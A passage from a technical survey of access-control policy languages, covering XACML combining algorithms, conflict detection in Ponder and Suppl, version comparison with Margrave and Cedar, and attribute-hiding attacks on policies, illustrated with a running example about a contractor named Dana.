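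The table that Li and colleagues print for weak consensus doesn't always preserve a conflict, though. A conflict followed by a permit gives conflict, but a permit followed by a conflict gives permit. If somebody moves rules B and C into a separate policy and places it after A, that policy returns conflict, but Dana gets a plain permit. Entering "conflict" in the two cells for a permit or a deny followed by a conflict fixes this. The table then matches Belnap's information join, where the grouping of rules doesn't change the result.

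PCL treats an error as a set of possible results. A permit rule that fails returns {permit, NotApplicable}, and a deny rule that fails returns {deny, NotApplicable}. PCL combines sets by applying the combining algorithm to every combination of their members. Under deny-overrides, {deny, NotApplicable} and {permit} give {deny, permit}, since the answer is deny if the failed rule applies and permit if it doesn't. Only one of these answers is right, but the error leaves it unclear which. In a conflict, both effects are known to apply.

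The four values form 15 non-empty sets, but the author fills in only 16 cells, which determine the treatment of errors. This treatment is also finer than XACML's three kinds of Indeterminate, which can't distinguish {permit, deny} from {permit, deny, NotApplicable}. If the decision point passed on the whole set, an enforcement point could, for instance, grant access when the set contains permit but not deny.

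Keeping conflicts visible makes evaluation somewhat slower. Under deny-overrides, the program can stop at the first denial. Under weak consensus, after one denial it can skip the remaining deny rules but must keep checking permit rules, because any of them could conflict with the denial. Li and colleagues derive such shortcuts automatically from the automaton, and found that two existing XACML programs used only the simplest one, stopping once the result can no longer change.

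PCL can't express majority voting, where the decision is whichever of permit and deny has more votes. The machine would have to track the permits' lead, which can be any number given enough policies. Because the machine has a fixed number of states, two different leads must share a state. Suppose they are 3 and 7. After five more denials, the lead of 3 should end in deny and the lead of 7 in permit, but the machine gives the same answer to both.

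An extended version, PCL+, gives the machine a stack, which grows with each vote for the side in the lead and shrinks with each vote against it. This handles simple majority, but not a rule under which either side needs more than half of all the policies, including those that don't apply, because that would take two tallies. Li and colleagues themselves thought writing algorithms with a stack was too cumbersome and error-prone.

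Majority voting may not be worth that trouble in access control. Rules A and C would outvote rule B and let Dana in. If the security team then added two copies of rule B under other names, the vote would be three to two against her. Neither result depends much on whether the client approved Dana. Voting makes sense when each policy belongs to a different party with an equal say, but few organisations write their rules that way.

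### What XACML's algorithms can't express

Crampton and Williams, in *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, asked which ways of combining two policies an author can build by nesting XACML's standard algorithms. They left out errors and only-one-applicable, an algorithm that didn't seem very useful to them.

Deny-overrides and permit-overrides, together with one rule that always permits and one that always denies, are enough to build the other combining algorithms. They can even produce first-applicable, which depends on rule order although neither of them does. To get first-applicable for rules r and s, a policy author combines r and s under deny-overrides, then combines r with the result under permit-overrides. If r permits, the outer step returns permit. If r denies, both steps return deny. If r doesn't apply, both steps return the result of s.

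Crampton and Williams found by exhaustive search that nesting these algorithms produces only 22 different operators on two policies. Each operator combines a permit and a deny into either permit or deny, so no nesting of the algorithms keeps a conflict visible.

They also proved that XACML can't express any operator that returns NotApplicable whenever either policy does. The two companies with the joint dataset might want such an operator, so that a joint committee's policy decides any request for which either company has no rule. In XACML, one company's permit or deny would stand when the other company's policy doesn't apply. Placing each company's policy inside deny-unless-permit and combining the two under deny-overrides requires both to permit. But it also turns a missing rule into a denial, so the committee's policy can't treat it differently from a deliberate refusal.

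PTaCL, a research language by Crampton and Morisset, replaces the list of combining algorithms with three operators. The first swaps permit and deny, and the second turns NotApplicable into deny. The third combines two results, giving deny if either is deny, permit if both are permit, and NotApplicable otherwise. Crampton and Morisset proved that these operators are functionally complete, meaning that they can express every possible table of permit, deny and NotApplicable.

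Functional completeness guarantees that a formula exists but doesn't make it easy to find. Crampton and Williams's formula for permit-overrides uses PTaCL's operators eleven times when written out in full. They therefore looked for a canonically complete language, in which a program can derive the formula directly from the table. They found one by replacing PTaCL's second operator with one that swaps NotApplicable and deny.

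The method ranks deny lowest, NotApplicable in the middle and permit highest. For each row of the table whose result isn't deny, the program writes a term that returns the row's result when the inputs match the row and deny otherwise. The formula takes the highest value among the terms. Only one row can match any given inputs, so the formula returns that row's result if the row has a term. If it has none, the row's result is deny, and every term returns deny.

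An author could fill in a table of decisions and leave the algebra to a program. Crampton and Williams expected this to reduce mistakes but left testing it to future work. A table for two policies needs 9 rows, while one for ten needs 59,049, or more than a million with a fourth value for conflict.

### How well the logics fit XACML

A logic can help analyse existing XACML policies only if it reproduces XACML's decisions, including those about errors. Ramli and colleagues compared Belnap's logic, D-algebra and their own six-valued logic on this point.

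Ni, Bertino and Lobo (2009) introduced D-algebra in *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions*. For XACML, it represents a decision as a set of possible results, much as PCL does, and combines decisions using union, complement and a test of whether two sets are equal. Ni and colleagues claim that it is the only algebra that can express every table of decisions and also lets a program compute the formula efficiently.

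The six values of Ramli and colleagues are permit, deny, NotApplicable and XACML 3.0's three kinds of Indeterminate. They write each value as a pair of numbers, the first for deny and the second for permit, where 1 means that the effect applies, ½ that it might, and 0 that it doesn't. The table shows what the logics return under permit-overrides. The second column uses the formula that they attribute to Bruns and Huth, and the third a corrected version:

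| Results to combine | Belnap, conflict becomes deny | Belnap, conflict becomes permit | D-algebra | Six values and XACML 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, failed permit rule | Deny | Permit | {Permit} | Permit |
| Deny, failed permit rule | Deny | Permit | {Permit, deny} | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Two failed permit rules | Deny | Permit | {Permit} | Indeterminate{P} |

Belnap's logic has no value for an error, so these formulas treat an error as "both". Ramli and colleagues are right to criticise the denial in the first row, but the fault is in the formula, which resolves conflicts to deny and so behaves like deny-overrides. Resolving conflicts to permit corrects that row but leaves the other two wrong, because the formula then permits the request based on a rule that may not apply. Treating errors as "neither" would also fail, since the second row would then be a definite deny. The logic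 needs more values to handle errors as well as conflicts.

The case against D-algebra is mixed. Ramli and colleagues interpret {permit, deny} in the second row as a conflict and count it as a mismatch. Under PCL's interpretation of such sets, it is correct and more exact than XACML's answer, because the result must be permit if the failed rule applies and deny if it doesn't. The third row is a real error, since two failed permit rules shouldn't produce a definite permit. If the algebra can express every table, as its designers claim, a better formula exists.

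The six-valued logic fits best, as expected, since its designers built it from the text of the standard. It differs on first-applicable, where it keeps the kind of error that occurred, while OASIS has the level above treat the error as Indeterminate{DP}. It also discards conflicts, as XACML does. To apply deny-overrides, it first takes the larger number in each position, so Dana's three results, [0, 1], [1, 0] and [0, 1], give [1, 1], the pair for a conflict. It then rewrites this as [1, 0], a plain deny.

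In an appendix, Ramli and colleagues keep [1, 1] as a separate value and add [1, ½] and [½, 1] for a definite result that conflicts with a possible one. The resulting nine values distinguish errors from conflicts. Ramli and colleagues suggest that a conflict may be a good indication that a policy is badly designed.

### Somebody still has to decide

One objection is that a file server must either grant or refuse a request to open a file. It can't return "both", so the conflict value only postpones the choice.

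Delaying the choice can still improve it, as it did when the project manager's policy settled Dana's request. The server can also make a safe decision and keep the conflict visible by refusing access at once and sending the conflict to an administrator. In *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016) separate combining decisions from enforcing the result in a working language, FACPL. Its combining algorithms include both kinds of consensus, and a separate setting determines whether the enforcement point is biased towards refusal or permission. However, FACPL has no result reserved for conflicts, so its enforcement point can't handle them separately.

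A more serious problem is that many conflicts are intended. OASIS's rule against Joe, the indiscreet vice president, conflicts with the general permission whenever he requests the financial data. If each such request produced a report, administrators would soon stop reading the reports. Policy authors can avoid this by resolving the conflicts they created themselves. The person who wrote both rules about vice presidents can combine them with deny-overrides and pass on a plain deny. The conflict value then marks only conflicts between policies whose authors never consulted each other, which are worth reporting. Such reports are less useful in a firewall, which must handle a packet long before anyone could look into the conflict.

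The other common objection is that administrators won't write algebra, though they may not need to. Crampton and Williams suggest that a program could keep offering familiar names such as deny-overrides and translate them into the basic operators, and Margheri and colleagues built an editor for developers with no training in formal methods. But someone must still understand the operators well enough to choose among them, and slips in the published tables and formulas for weak consensus, permit-overrides and D-algebra show that specialists also find this hard. Li and colleagues hoped that XACML would adopt weak and strong consensus, but neither is among the standard algorithms in XACML 3.0 or ACAL.

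## The case for finding conflicts before the policy runs

Even when a policy language keeps conflicts visible, an administrator learns of a conflict only after a request triggers it, when a user is already waiting for access. Static conflict detection searches the rules for conflicts before the policy takes effect. Most researchers who work on it accept that a system needs some precedence rule, but they object that such a rule resolves mistakes and deliberate exceptions in the same way, without alerting whoever wrote the policy to either.

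Rule C permits Dana to read "apollo", but under deny-overrides it has no effect while Dana is a contractor. The manager who wrote it gets no warning and finds out only when Dana complains. If a mistake lets someone in instead, perhaps nobody will complain. Flegkas, Pavlou and colleagues, who work on network management, credit earlier research with comparing policy conflicts to software bugs. On this view, a policy's author should fix a conflict before release, as a programmer would fix a bug.

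### Four kinds of policy in Ponder

Much of this work comes from Imperial College London, where researchers designed a language called Ponder for managing networks and other distributed systems. A Ponder policy names a subject, which can be a person or a program, the actions it concerns and usually a target to act on. Damianou, Dulay and colleagues (2000), in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, describe four basic kinds:

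| Policy | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Permits or forbids an action | Trainee test engineers may not run performance tests on routers |
| Refrain | Requires the subject to hold back, even from something it has permission to do | Test engineers must not disclose results to developers while testing is in progress |
| Delegation | Lets a subject pass on some of its own permissions | Network administrators may lend domain administrators control of certain switches for 24 hours |
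| Obligation | Requires the subject to act when an event occurs | After three failed logins, the security administrator disables the account |

A refrain policy resembles a prohibition, except that the subject enforces it, not the system that holds the target. The developers would probably be glad to see the test results early, so it makes little sense to rely on their side to refuse them.

Lupu and Sloman's method treats two policies as a potential conflict if they share at least one subject, one action and one target, and their signs clash. *Modality Conflicts*, a lecture slide from Imperial College London, lists three clashing pairs: permission with prohibition, obligation with refrain, and obligation with prohibition. A permission and a refrain policy don't clash, because the subject can obey both by not using the permission.

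Suppose Ponder's ban on router tests covers 12 trainees and 200 routers. The London office adds a policy that permits its 30 network staff to test and restart its 50 routers. Three of the trainees are among the London staff. The overlap consists of three people, one action (testing) and 50 routers, or 150 combinations of person and router. A program can find this overlap without a definition of a performance test.

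Neither policy names the London trainees, and the two authors may never have thought about them. Specificity can't settle the conflict, since the ban covers fewer people in London than London's policy does, but more routers. Deny-overrides would refuse the trainees, which may be right, but London may have written its policy so that trainees could learn the job. If the program reports the overlap, the authors can decide whether to allow the trainees while they still remember their reasons for each policy.

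### Conflicts between two permissions

Comparing the signs of policies can't find every conflict. One policy may let a manager approve payments and another let the same manager sign the cheques. Both are permissions, so there is no modality conflict. Together, though, they let one person pay out money without anyone else checking. Lupu and Sloman include cheque signing among their examples of conflict. A program can't detect this conflict unless someone specifies that the two actions should stay separate.

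In this approach, administrators state such requirements in meta-policies, which are policies about other policies. Imperial College London's *Meta-Policies* describes an early version that used Prolog, a logic programming language. In Ponder, one meta-policy searches for pairs of policies where one lets a subject submit a budget and the other lets the same subject approve it. If it finds any, it raises an error and passes on the pairs. Another meta-policy looks for managers with permission to withdraw the policies that govern them.

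The budget check may be too strict for a small office where all three accountants need to do both jobs. Damianou and colleagues therefore also show a rule for cheques that applies at run time. Every accountant may issue cheques and approve payments, but nobody may approve a cheque they issued. The rule compares the accountant's identity with the issuer recorded on the cheque. The policy's writer can't know the issuer in advance, so a static check can confirm that the policy contains this condition, but the system has to apply it at run time.

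Meta-policies catch only the conflicts that somebody thought of. In *Policy Conflict Filtering for Call Control*, Campbell and Turner try to reduce the work of listing conflicts by hand for telephone policies, which users write themselves. Experts annotate each action with its effects, and a program called RECAP finds pairs of actions whose effects are likely to clash. For example, if two actions both change where a call goes, the program can flag the pair without anyone listing it. A person still guides the choice of pairs, and the system handles the remaining conflicts at run time.

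### False alarms and missed conflicts

Many overlaps between policies can't lead to a conflict in practice. If one policy applies only from nine to noon and the other only from four to six, no request can satisfy both. Ponder's compiler separates time conditions from conditions on the system's state because a program can compare periods of time directly. State conditions are harder to compare. Two states of the same machine may exclude each other, but whether a test is in progress while a certain person is on duty depends on events.

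*Static Conflict Detection for a Policy Language* (Trieu, Dockins and Tolmach, 2015) uses a more general filter. Its language, Suppl, has event-condition-action rules, which trigger an action when an event occurs and a condition holds. In the paper's example, one rule sends email from trusted addresses to the inbox, and another sends email to the spam folder if the recipient has complained about the sender. The policy writer declares that sending the same message to both places is a conflict, because the compiler can't infer this.

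The compiler then lists every pair of paths through the rules that start from the same event and end in conflicting actions. For each pair, it writes a formula that is true when the conditions on both paths hold, and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true and can handle formulas about numbers. If no such values exist, the compiler drops the pair. Here a recipient may well have complained about a trusted sender, so the compiler reports the conflict.

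Trieu and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that, for the core of the language, this method never discards a real conflict. The compiler can still report conflicts that can't happen, because the solver can't always show that a formula can never be true.

The number of reports is a problem even when every overlap is real. A company with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs to compare, and many of the overlaps will be deliberate exceptions. Leaving out conflicts where the more specific rule takes precedence shortens the list, but it also hides cases where that rule is the mistake. A better filter would let policy authors mark an exception as intended and show it again only when one of the two rules changes.

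Conflicts are also harder to find because group membership changes. If the tool uses today's membership lists, it misses the conflict that appears when a trainee moves to London next month, but if it assumes that any two groups might share a member, it reports many overlaps that will never occur. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) addresses the more general problem by modelling the changing environment along with the policy, and identifies several questions about such a system that a program can always answer.

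### Comparing two versions of a policy

An administrator who edits a working policy often wants to know only what the edit changed, not whether all the rules are consistent. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi et al., 2005) describes a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator quickly changes the policy, reloads the page, and sees that the information is gone, but nobody knows what else the change did. Change-impact analysis computes exactly which requests get different decisions under the old and new versions.

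The Margrave tool analyses XACML policies by turning each one into a decision diagram. Each node tests a yes-or-no condition about the request, such as whether the user is a contractor, and the results lead to permit, deny or NotApplicable. Every path tests conditions in the same order. Margrave stores identical parts of the diagram only once and leaves out tests that make no difference. These savings matter because 50 conditions allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of results.

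Some combinations can't occur. Users can declare, for example, that every contractor is also a member of staff, and Margrave sends requests that break this constraint to a fourth endpoint, "excluded".

To combine two rules, Margrave walks through both diagrams together, following the same answers in each. The combining algorithm determines the result recorded at the ends. To compare two policies, Margrave walks through their diagrams in the same way but records both results as a pair, such as "deny to permit". Each policy has four endpoints, so there are 16 possible pairs. The result is a third diagram with at most as many nodes as the product of the first two diagrams' node counts, and usually far fewer.

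Dana's folder makes a small example. Suppose an administrator wants rule C to take effect and replaces deny-overrides with first-applicable, leaving the rules in the order A, B, C. Once the administrator has declared that contractors are staff, that Dana is a contractor, and that "apollo" lies inside "projects", the comparison gives:

| Request | Deny-overrides | First-applicable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
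| Staff who aren't contractors read under "projects" | Permit | Permit | Permit to permit |
| Contractors read under "projects" | Deny | Permit | Deny to permit |
| Anything else | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | None |

Dana can now read the file, so a test with Dana's account would pass. But every other contractor can now read everything under "projects" too. Apart from the excluded requests, the difference diagram checks only four conditions: whether the request is to read, whether the file is under "projects", whether the user is staff, and whether the user is a contractor. None of them involves Dana or "apollo", which suggests that rule C still has no effect.

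The administrator can then query the difference, for instance to find which groups appear in any change from deny to permit. The answer is "contractors", which is much broader than Dana alone. If the administrator changes the order to C, B, A and compares again with the original, the only difference is that Dana's reads of "apollo" go from deny to permit, as the administrator wanted.

### What Margrave found

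Fisler and colleagues demonstrate Margrave on a university's rules for grades. They start with requirements such as "no student may assign final grades", and Margrave finds requests that violate them. One request combines receiving a grade with assigning one, which XACML allows because an action field can hold several values. The policy permits receiving grades, so it allows the whole request, including the forbidden action. Another violation involves someone who is both a professor and a student.

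The next version of the policy adds teaching assistants and mistakenly gives them the same rights as professors. Teaching assistants should handle only internal grades, which professors use to work out final grades. Comparing this version with the previous one shows eight kinds of newly permitted requests, four of which involve final grades. An administrator who reads the list should see that something is wrong, even without having written down any requirements.

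Fisler and colleagues conclude that comparing versions of a policy finds most of the errors that checking it against requirements does. They base this on a policy so small that the output was eight lines long, and a reader of 800 lines might miss the same mistake. A comparison also can't reveal an error that both versions share, and their comparisons start only after they have fixed the mistakes in the first policy.

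Their larger test used Continue, a web application that manages papers and reviews for academic conferences. One of the four authors had written its first version, and several conferences had used it. The team had adopted an explicit access policy after testing revealed errors involving people with conflicting roles, and they translated that policy into XACML for this work. On a 1.5 GHz processor with 512 MB of memory, a typical machine for the time, they measured:

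| Step | Size or time |
|---|---|
| Questions in the policy | 50 |
| Nodes in the policy's diagram | 1,268, or 817 with constraints |
| Reading and converting the policy | About 2 seconds |
| Checking each of 12 requirements | Too fast to measure in milliseconds |
| Comparing two versions | 2 milliseconds |
| Nodes in the difference diagram | 1,133 |

The checks found some errors that came from how Fisler and colleagues had modelled the application, and others that appeared to be real bugs, which they were still investigating. The analysis was fast enough for an administrator to rerun it after every edit. When the team tried a natural encoding of the policy in Alloy, a general modelling tool, Alloy ran out of memory on less than a third of the policy.

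Speed on one policy doesn't guarantee speed on others. In the worst case, the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of questions, and the order of the questions can greatly affect it. A member of the information security division at a major American financial institution told the team that the only clear upper limit there was about 100 questions. The team estimated that a European bank's policy would need at least 432. However, engineers regularly use similar diagrams to verify hardware with hundreds of variables.

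Margrave also left out parts of XACML, including complex conditions, hierarchical resources and obligations. It used only three results, leaving out Indeterminate, so it couldn't have found the wrong refusal that Dana got when the database of course results failed. It also treated each condition as an independent yes-or-no question. If one rule concerned patients under 16 and another concerned patients of 16 or over, its analysis would include patients who were both, unless a user added a constraint to exclude them.

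### Solvers for cloud policies

SMT solvers can reason about ages, dates and text directly. AWS uses one in Zelkova, a tool that translates access policies for its cloud services into formulas. Write P(q) if some rule in a policy allows request q, and D(q) if some rule explicitly denies it. The policy allows q when P(q) ∧ ¬D(q) is true. To compare an old version with a new one, marked with a prime, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

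P′(q) ∧ ¬D′(q) ∧ ¬(P(q) ∧ ¬D(q)).

A new version of a policy grants new access only if it allows some request that the old version didn't. Showing that no such request exists rules out new access for every file name and address a request might contain, even though their number is unlimited. AWS offers this kind of analysis to customers through IAM Access Analyzer. It can check a proposed policy for new access before anyone installs it, and it can find resources that outsiders can reach.

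Comparing two versions of one policy can miss new access that comes through another policy. Suppose one policy contains only the ban on contractors, a separate policy permits staff to read the folder, and somebody deletes the ban. Both versions of the first policy allow nothing, so comparing them alone reveals no new access, even though contractors can now read the folder through the second policy. The solver finds the change only if the formula includes both policies. Margrave would at least show a change from deny to NotApplicable when comparing the first policy alone, because it distinguishes these two kinds of refusal.

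AWS designed Cedar for this sort of analysis. Cutler and colleagues describe a translation from Cedar into formulas that is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference between two sets of policies, there is none. Completeness means that any difference it reports is real, so administrators don't have to sort through false alarms like those Suppl's compiler can produce. In 2025 AWS released Cedar Analysis, a set of open-source tools that lets developers run such comparisons on their own policies.

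Cedar's analyser considers every possible state of the application's data. For Dana's folder, it can't classify rule C as useless under deny-overrides, because the data might list Dana as neither staff nor a contractor but, say, an outside auditor. Rules A and B would then not apply, and only rule C would let Dana read "apollo". The comparison with Margrave above was simpler because the administrator had declared Dana a contractor. Policy authors need to supply current facts to learn which rules matter now, but should leave them out if they want a guarantee that holds when the data changes.

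Cedar's proofs in Lean are about a mathematical model of the language, but the program that applications run is written in Rust. Cedar's developers test the program against the model by running both on large numbers of randomly generated policies and requests and checking that the decisions match. Matching decisions are good evidence that the program follows the model, but they don't prove it.

### Why an analysable language has to be smaller

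If a rule's condition may contain any computation, no program can decide in every case whether two policies ever give different results, because that is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs do. Designers who want complete answers must limit what a condition can contain. Cedar, for example, has no loops and can compare text only for equality or against simple wildcard patterns.

Two ordinary features, negation and recursion (rules that refer back to themselves), can together leave a policy's outcome undetermined. In their survey of policy languages, Damianou and colleagues identify this mixture as a main difficulty in using first-order logic for policies. Suppose one rule says Dana may read a file if Eli may not, and another says Eli may read it if Dana may not. Either could have access, and the rules don't determine which. Stratified logic forbids circular references that pass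 through a "not". With that restriction, programs can evaluate the rules in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the policy. Jajodia and colleagues accepted this restriction in the language for their authorization framework.

Restricting a policy language can move the difficult part of a policy into the application. If Cedar can't express a calculation, the application has to perform it and pass in the result as a fact. The analyser will then consider every possible value of that fact, including values the application never produces, and it won't detect errors in the calculation. Margrave's developers later took the opposite approach. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides on the newer version, recommends analysing policies together with the systems around them, putting expressiveness before speed, and showing users example scenarios rather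 than proofs.

For access control, the smaller language seems the better choice. Most access-control conditions compare a few facts about users and files, and a developer can write an unusual calculation in ordinary code and test it there. False alarms are easier to justify in Suppl, which was meant to cover policies for critical systems, such as the response to an engine failure in flight. Someone may have to review a conflict that can't happen, but the policy author can still describe the situation in full.

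## Does a decision stay predictable when rules or facts are added?

Margrave and Cedar's analyser can show what an edit to a particular policy changes. A language may also offer guarantees that hold for every policy written in it, for example that adding a rule never takes away access somebody already has. Which guarantees it can offer depends largely on its combining algorithm. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) defines five properties for comparing languages by such guarantees.

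### Five properties

Here p(q) is the decision of policy p on request q, and ⊕(p₁, …, pₙ) is the policy that combines p₁ to pₙ. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi rank decisions only by whether they grant access. Of permit, deny and NotApplicable, only permit does. d ≤ d′ holds unless d grants access and d′ doesn't. q ⊑ q′ means that q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more.

| Property | Meaning | Formula |
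|---|---|---|
| Determinism | A request never gets two different decisions | If p can return d and d′ for q, then d = d′ |
| Totality | Every request gets a decision | For every p and q, some d exists that p returns for q |
| Safety | Adding facts to a request never turns a grant into a refusal | If q ⊑ q′, then p(q) ≤ p(q′) |
| Independent composition | The results of the parts determine the result of the whole | ⊕(p₁, …, pₙ)(q) = f(q, p₁(q), …, pₙ(q)) for some fixed f |
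| Monotonicity | Adding a rule or policy never turns a grant into a refusal | ⊕(p₁, …, pₙ)(q) ≤ ⊕(p₁, …, pᵢ, p′, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ)(q) |

Safety matters because a program may not have all the facts when it requests a decision. In an unsafe language, leaving out a fact can cause the policy to grant access it would otherwise refuse. A safe language prevents this as long as the facts in the request are true.

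Independent composition lets a reader answer a question such as "What if Bob asks to write to the log?" by checking each part of the policy separately. Without it, the reader may also have to compare the parts' conditions.

### How the four schemes compare

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi didn't examine most-specific-takes-precedence, but their definitions apply to it as well. The table assumes default deny, no errors, and conditions that test only for the presence of facts:

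| Scheme | Deterministic and total | Safe | Independent composition | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Permit-overrides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-applicable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Most-specific-takes-precedence | Only with a tie-breaker | No | No | No |

Two rules for Dana's folder show that safety and monotonicity can fail. Rule A permits staff to read "projects", and rule B denies contractors that access. With rule A alone, Dana can read the folder. Adding rule B removes her access under deny-overrides, under first-applicable if B goes above A, and under specificity because contractors are a narrower group than staff. Under permit-overrides, rule A still lets Dana read the folder, no matter what anyone adds.

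If both rules remain, with B above A, but the request omits the fact that Dana is a contractor, Rule B no longer applies. The same three schemes then grant access that they would refuse if the request were complete. Permit-overrides grants it either way.

The two properties fail together because adding facts works like adding rules. If conditions test only for the presence of facts, every rule that applies to a request still applies when facts are added, and more rules may apply. A monotonic scheme is therefore also safe. Hiding a fact works like deleting every rule that depends on it.

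Permit-overrides is no longer safe if conditions can test for the absence of a fact. In Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's main example, one rule permits anyone who isn't a faculty member to enrol in courses. If the program treats every unlisted fact as false, a faculty member can enrol when the request omits their faculty status. Default permit also makes permit-overrides unsafe. With rule B as the only rule, Dana gets in unless the request includes the fact that Dana is a contractor.

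Only specificity lacks independent composition, because it has to compare the rules' conditions. Suppose Dana is on staff, and one policy permits staff and denies Dana, while another permits Dana and denies staff. In both policies, the first rule permits Dana's request and the second denies it. Specificity applies the rule about Dana because it is narrower, so it denies the request under the first policy and permits it under the second. No fixed function of the two rules' results can give both answers.

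Rule-combining schemes rarely differ in determinism or totality. Margheri and colleagues proved that their language, FACPL, has both properties. They also proved that two requests get the same decision if they agree on every attribute the policy names, so adding an attribute the policy doesn't name can't change the decision.

### What the languages showed

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi found that Core XACML, the part of XACML that Margrave handles, is deterministic and total and has independent composition, but is neither safe nor monotonic. They show both failures with one first-applicable policy, whose first rule denies doctors access to a log and whose second rule permits everyone. Core XACML is not safe because a doctor gains access if the request omits the role. It is not monotonic because adding the first rule to a policy that contains only the second takes access away from doctors.

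Tschantz and Krishnamurthi also tested three languages based on first-order logic, in which a policy grants access if the permission follows from its rules and the facts in the request. They call the most general one FOL. Joseph Halpern and Vicky Weissman designed the other two, Lithium and the more restricted L5. All three are safe by Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's definition, but only L5 has independent composition.

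The counterexample for FOL and Lithium has one rule that permits students to read a log and another that permits people who aren't students. If the request doesn't include whether Bob is a student, neither rule alone proves that he may read the log, but together they do, because he must be one or the other. XACML 3.0 can't derive this permission, as in the earlier case of staff who had permission both inside and outside the office while the location system was down. A function that receives only the result of each rule can't detect that the two conditions cover every case. Independent composition makes a policy easier to read in parts, but it can also cause an unwanted refusal.

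Even in these safe languages, a person can gain access by withholding a fact. Suppose FOL contains rules A and B. If a request includes only the fact that Dana is staff, the result is permit. If it also includes the fact that Dana is a contractor, the rules prove both a permission and a prohibition, and the result is an error, which doesn't grant access, so Dana can get in by leaving out the contract. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's ordering treats a request that contradicts the policy as containing no information. The second request therefore doesn't count as a fuller version of the first, and the definition of safety doesn't cover the change. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012), which uses "monotonic" for a property much like safety, warns that this property depends on how requests are ordered.

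### Getting in by leaving something out

Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, describe an attribute-hiding attack, in which a user deliberately withholds an attribute to gain access. In their example, company A lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. If A implements this with a rule that permits everyone and a rule that denies people who work for B, combined under deny-overrides, someone who works for both companies can read the file by withholding the fact that they work for B.

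Default deny doesn't prevent this attack. The general permission applies whatever the request says about employers, so the policy never uses the default. Default deny would help if the permission depended on the hidden fact, because then the person would lose access by hiding it. The attack works when a requester can stop a prohibition from applying while a permission still applies.

PTaCL distinguishes a fact with the wrong value from one that is missing altogether. If the request lists no employer, PTaCL keeps both possible results of the prohibition, much as PCL does after an error. The enforcement point then grants access only if permit is the sole possible decision. For A's file, this gives:

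| Employers in the request | Result of the prohibition | Possible decisions | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Deny | Deny | Refused |
| None, because the person hid both | Deny or NotApplicable | Deny or permit | Refused |
| A, because the person hid B | NotApplicable | Permit | Granted |
| A, because the person works only for A | NotApplicable | Permit | Granted |

PTaCL stops a person who hides everything but not one who hides only B. XACML's setting for missing facts has the same gap because it detects only an empty list, and this list still contains A. Crampton and Morisset prove that a person gains nothing by hiding facts if policies use no operator that treats a missing fact as a non-match and the source of the facts returns either all the values of an attribute or none. Under these conditions, if q′ ⊆ q, then p(q) ⊆ p(q′), where p(q) is now a set of possible decisions. Removing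 facts from a request can therefore only add possible decisions, and any added decision other than permit leads to a refusal.

For sources that might return only some of the values, they offer a stricter method. It limits the tests a policy can contain and replaces deny-overrides with an operator under which NotApplicable outweighs permit. The person who hides B then gets NotApplicable and is refused, but so is the person who works only for A. The last two rows of the table contain the same request, so no policy can treat the two people differently. Company A needs either a complete list of employers from a source that its staff can't edit, or proof that a person has no other job.

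Griesmayer and Morisset later built ATRAP, a tool that checks policies for this weakness automatically (*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, 2013). They call a policy p resistant if p(q) = {permit} whenever q′ ⊆ q and p(q′) = {permit}. ATRAP searches for a counterexample to resistance, then for a proof of resistance that a program can check. Its answers are correct, but it sometimes finds neither a counterexample nor a proof.

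They illustrate resistance with a fictional organisation in which nobody may review a document submitted by someone of the same nationality. For a document from an Austrian, one policy denies Austrians and permits everyone else. A reviewer with French and Austrian citizenship can get around it by showing only the French citizenship. A second policy permits French citizens and denies everyone else. It is resistant because hiding a nationality never helps. But it also lets the reviewer with both citizenships see the document even after showing both, which breaks the organisation's rule. Resistance guarantees only that people gain nothing by hiding facts, so someone still has to check that the policy makes the right decision when people hide nothing.

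*On missing attributes in access control* models the retrieval of facts as non-deterministic or probabilistic. One can then evaluate every fuller request that the received one might stand for, but their number grows very quickly. A person who shows one of 200 nationalities could in principle hold any combination of the other 199, which gives 2¹⁹⁹ possibilities. Morisset, Willemse and Zannone (2018) reduce the work by using decision diagrams and letting users rule out impossible combinations. In seconds, they analysed two real cases that the original method couldn't have handled. For A's file, however, the calculation would only confirm that anyone who lists A might also work for B, and the company would lock out its own staff if it refused everyone in that position.

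*Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* proposes deciding from the available facts, and how closely they relate to one another, when others are missing. This seems better suited to facts missing by accident, because someone hiding a fact may also be able to choose which others to show.

Refusing every request with a missing fact isn't practical either. In *New Issue#66*, a discussion on OASIS's XACML mailing list, a contributor describes one rule that permits web users with an authenticated cookie and another that permits applications inside the company's network. An internal application has no reason to send a cookie. The contributor concludes that it is very hard to tell which facts are missing without evaluating the policy and asking for them one at a time. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi see an advantage in this, since the system collects only the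 facts it needs. But starting with an incomplete request is safe only if the policy can't grant access too early.

### Which guarantees are worth having

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi intend their properties as descriptions of languages, not as requirements for every language. Under default deny, for example, prohibitions have no effect unless they sometimes take access away, so a language with effective prohibitions cannot be monotonic. Permit-overrides has the best row in the table because its prohibitions never take access away.

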